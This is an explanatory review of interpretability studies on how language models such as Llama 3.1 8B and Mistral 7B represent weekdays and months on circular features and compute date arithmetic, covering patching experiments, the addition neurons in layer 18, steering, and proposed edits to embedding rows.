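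In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt that named the new day, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying only the five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Moving a day within the plane of the sparse autoencoder's circle also shifted Mistral 7B towards the new answer. At layer 8, it left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the circular probe's plane. The autoencoder's plane was also effective in neighbouring layers. At layer 6 it gave a difference of 2.32, whereas the probe's plane from layer 8 left the two answers about level. The autoencoder learned its features from general text, so this is good evidence that the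 model reads the day from a plane that exists outside these 49 prompts.

The researchers also placed activations inside and outside the circle, at up to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

None of this shows that the model adds angles. A later layer could use the angle only to identify the day, then find the answer by another method, such as a memorised table. The interventions would still succeed.

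The evidence about the answer itself was more indirect. At the last token, the leading principal components showed no circle of answers, so the researchers subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or the interval alone. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the first two principal components of the remainder showed the seven answers on a clear circle. The researchers suggested that the model might generate the answer with something like the Clock algorithm. But a model that had found the answer another way might also represent it on a circle, because it represents days that way elsewhere.

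### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of one of the models above. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", along with similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and ordinary addition problems. The intervals went up to two full cycles, such as twenty-four months.

The model's errors are evidence against rotation around a calendar circle. With months numbered from 1 for January, the model was always right when the starting month's number plus the interval was at most 12. Its accuracy fell to 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and to 31% for totals from 25 to 36. On a circle, adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January, so passing the end of the year should make no difference. However, larger totals also tend to involve longer intervals, which could be harder for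 other reasons.

To find where the model combines the month and the interval, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. It takes two prompts, copies the part of the activation along those directions from one to the other, and adjusts the directions until the answer changes as if only the starting month had changed. At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, such swaps worked on 93% to 99% of held-out pairs for starting months, weekdays and hours, and for their intervals. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. The feed-forward part of layer 18 therefore does much of the combining.

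Researchers tested what the model computes by copying activations along the answer's directions in layer 18 from a question about months into a plain addition prompt. After "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, which is 6 + 8. The totals 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both mean September. These results showed that the model had not yet rotated round the year at layer 18. If it had, the first example should have produced something equivalent to February, and 9 and 21 would have been indistinguishable. The model gave the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never output a month.

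Copying in the reverse direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, also worked. It tended to produce "February", about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions. The researchers had found the directions for each task separately, so the search had not trained those directions to convert between months and numbers, which makes the result much harder to dismiss as a product of the search.

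The method also explains some wrong answers. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, the patched addition prompt still revealed the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

### Which circles do the adding

The totals lie on circles, but with the periods of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary additions to read the sine and cosine of the total at each period, and found clear signals at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes also showed circles for months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire, a research company that took part in the study, describes the addition in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* as several small problems solved in parallel. For 6 + 8, the total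 is 0 on the circle of period 2, and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. These three circles fix only the last digit, so telling 14 (February) from 4 (April) requires a longer period.

Much of the work falls to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18. The researchers set either these neurons or all the others in that layer's feed-forward part to zero, leaving the other layers alone:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
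|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days later | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, up to 12 months later | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours later | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Almost everything that layer 18 contributes to these tasks passes through the 28 neurons. Without them, accuracy is still well above chance, so the model must get many of the answers some other way.

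Each of the neurons responds periodically to the total and writes to the circle with the same period. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities computed from the hidden vector. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mostly on the starting time and another that depends mostly on the interval. The Clock algorithm requires this kind of multiplication, of a function of one number by a function of the other. Llama appears to do something close to clock arithmetic, but on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7, 12 or 24.

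To test the circles directly, the researchers changed the total's position on all the relevant circles at once. Moving it to 6, for example, should make the model answer "June" whatever the question was. This worked on average for every task, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius, and it failed for some prompts, including "three months after January". Goodfire treats the steering as proof that the model computes with these circles, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the enlargement leaves the explanation incomplete. The transfers between tasks are better evidence because they use activations at their natural size.

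### What remains for the calendar circle to do

Feucht and colleagues found the calendar circle in Llama-3.1-8B at the token for the starting month or day throughout the layers. At the last token, where the model finds the answer, they couldn't reliably detect a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer starts to emerge at layer 18. On its own, this absence is weak evidence against calendar rotation, because their probe looked only at the first five principal components. The circle of answers in Mistral 7B was also invisible in the leading components until researchers removed the effects of the starting day and the interval. The main evidence against calendar rotation comes from the totals above 12.

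These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions. If the model reads "August" from a circle of months, converts it to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to "February", then moving August to another point on the circle will change the answer, as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* observed. The circle would store the month at the start, and perhaps again at the end, but the addition would happen elsewhere. Nobody has yet worked out how the model converts 14 to "February", so the circle might also help with that step.

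This account may not hold for every model. The experiments on totals tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards. Mistral 7B, which had the clearest circle of answers, could work differently.

Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. The transfers between tasks made most sense if Monday counted as 5, but the steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings agree for Saturday, which would be 10 in the first, because circles of period 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 10 from 0. They are more confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, as the large drop in the table suggests.

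### Do the gaps between the days mean anything?

A circle through the seven days of the week suggests that the positions between days also have meaning, for instance that Monday evening lies between Monday and Tuesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported some support for this. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday.

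*Spokes, not a Ring* repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The times shifted the days in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then took sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Wednesday up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same length off the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", moved the prediction by between one and two hours. The model represents the time of day, but apparently doesn't read it from the ring.

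Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gaps either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. They moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely, and their radius was 21% to 27% smaller at an even split.

For a broader search, the researchers took 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. The text before a weekday shifts the activations for all seven days together, and the raw activations scatter so widely that they seem to cover the gaps between the days. To remove the shared shift, the researchers put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter within each day fell to 0.23 ring radii, about a third of its original size, leaving seven separate clusters.

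Every excerpt ended in the name of a day, so other words could still lie in the gaps. The sparse autoencoder clusters from Mistral 7B contain possible examples, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. These are separate words with related meanings, though, not intermediate values of the day or month.

The same study measured how strongly small changes at each point affect later layers. Earlier work had found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. The researchers changed the weekday's activation at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and measured the effect in layer 28 at the end of the sentence. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and higher between them. These seven low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

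The size of this contrast depends on the direction of the change. For movement along the ring, sensitivity at points between days was 3.7 times the sensitivity at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The spokes are therefore clear for movement around the ring in Llama and Mistral 7B, but barely present in GPT-2 XL. The researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify points that occur in real text.

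### Early layers and late layers

A model's answer can still be moved smoothly round the ring. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the activations in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for each day of the week as the answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 successive points along the curve. Between Monday and Thursday, the probability shifted steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they instead used a straight line between the same endpoints, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

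They also measured how much the outputs differed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. They then searched for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly from day to day, and the paths they found resembled the fitted curve much more than a straight line.

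This is convincing evidence that the ring in layer 28 controls the output in calendar order. It is weaker evidence about how the model found the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an activation in layer 28 passes through only a few more before its dot products with the rows of W_U give the logits. If the rows for the days lie roughly on a circle, a hidden vector that turns smoothly will give the highest logit to one day after another, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

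*Spokes, not a Ring* reproduced both patterns using the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Moving the starting day at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little effect near each day and a rapid change in between. Moving the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth change. The paper's explanation is that more layers can amplify or suppress differences after an early change. But the two changes were also made at different tokens, one for the day in the question and one for the answer, so depth may not be the only cause.

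A model can compute with a ring even if the gaps between the points mean nothing. The small networks that add modulo 113 do so by combining angles, although they never receive a number between 5 and 6. A language model could use a weekday circle in the same way with only seven isolated points. Evidence for spokes therefore counts against interpreting the arcs as intermediate times, but not against the Clock algorithm.

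### What an equivalent edit of the weights would be

All these experiments change activations. The same question about W_E calls for an edit to the table itself. Let B be a d-by-2 matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane of the weekdays in W_E, let μ be the mean of the seven rows, and let R be a rotation by one-seventh of a turn. The edit replaces each weekday's row x_i with

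x_i′ = x_i + B(R − I)Bᵀ(x_i − μ),

where I is the identity matrix. Within the plane, Monday's vector now lies about where Tuesday's used to be. If the model reads the day from this plane, "two days after Monday" should produce "Thursday".

The edit has to stay within the plane to be informative. Replacing Monday's entire row with Tuesday's would change the answer in any model that distinguishes the two words at all. But the seven rows also differ in other directions, which would still indicate Monday after the rotation. One could set those differences to zero, as the activation experiments do, and keep only the mean row and the circle:

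x_i′ = μ + BBᵀ(x_i − μ).

This applies circle isolation, which Zhong and colleagues used on small networks, to only seven rows of a much larger table. A useful comparison would keep a different plane with the same share of the variance.

Changing a token's row of W_E adds the same vector to the starting activation wherever the token occurs. It is therefore an intervention on activations before the first layer. The successful interventions in early layers suggest that it could work, but they don't guarantee it, because the first layers may build the circle that later layers use.

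The corresponding edit of W_U rotates the weekdays' rows in their own plane. Only the softmax follows W_U, so researchers could compute the edit's effect from stored final hidden vectors without running the layers again. The effect would show how much the choice between days depends on the plane, but not how the model arrived at the hidden vector. In a tied model, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, researchers would need separate copies of the matrix to make either edit alone.

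No one appears to have published either edit for the months or the weekdays. The closest experiments are on number embeddings. Zhou and colleagues transplanted whole pretrained rows, and Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted four rows to fit a periodic pattern.

The results on base-10 addition also suggest editing a different part of the rows. Feucht and colleagues compared the weekday rows of Llama-3.1-8B with those of the numbers up to 30. In W_U, Tuesday was most similar to 16 and Wednesday to 17, which fits a numbering with Monday as 5 if only the last digit matters. In W_E the pattern was very noisy, so the model may convert days to numbers mainly in its layers. One could test this for months by adding the difference between the W_E rows for 9 and 8 to the row for "August". If the conversion begins in W_E, the answer to "six months after August" should move from February towards March, even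 though the edit doesn't use the circle of months.
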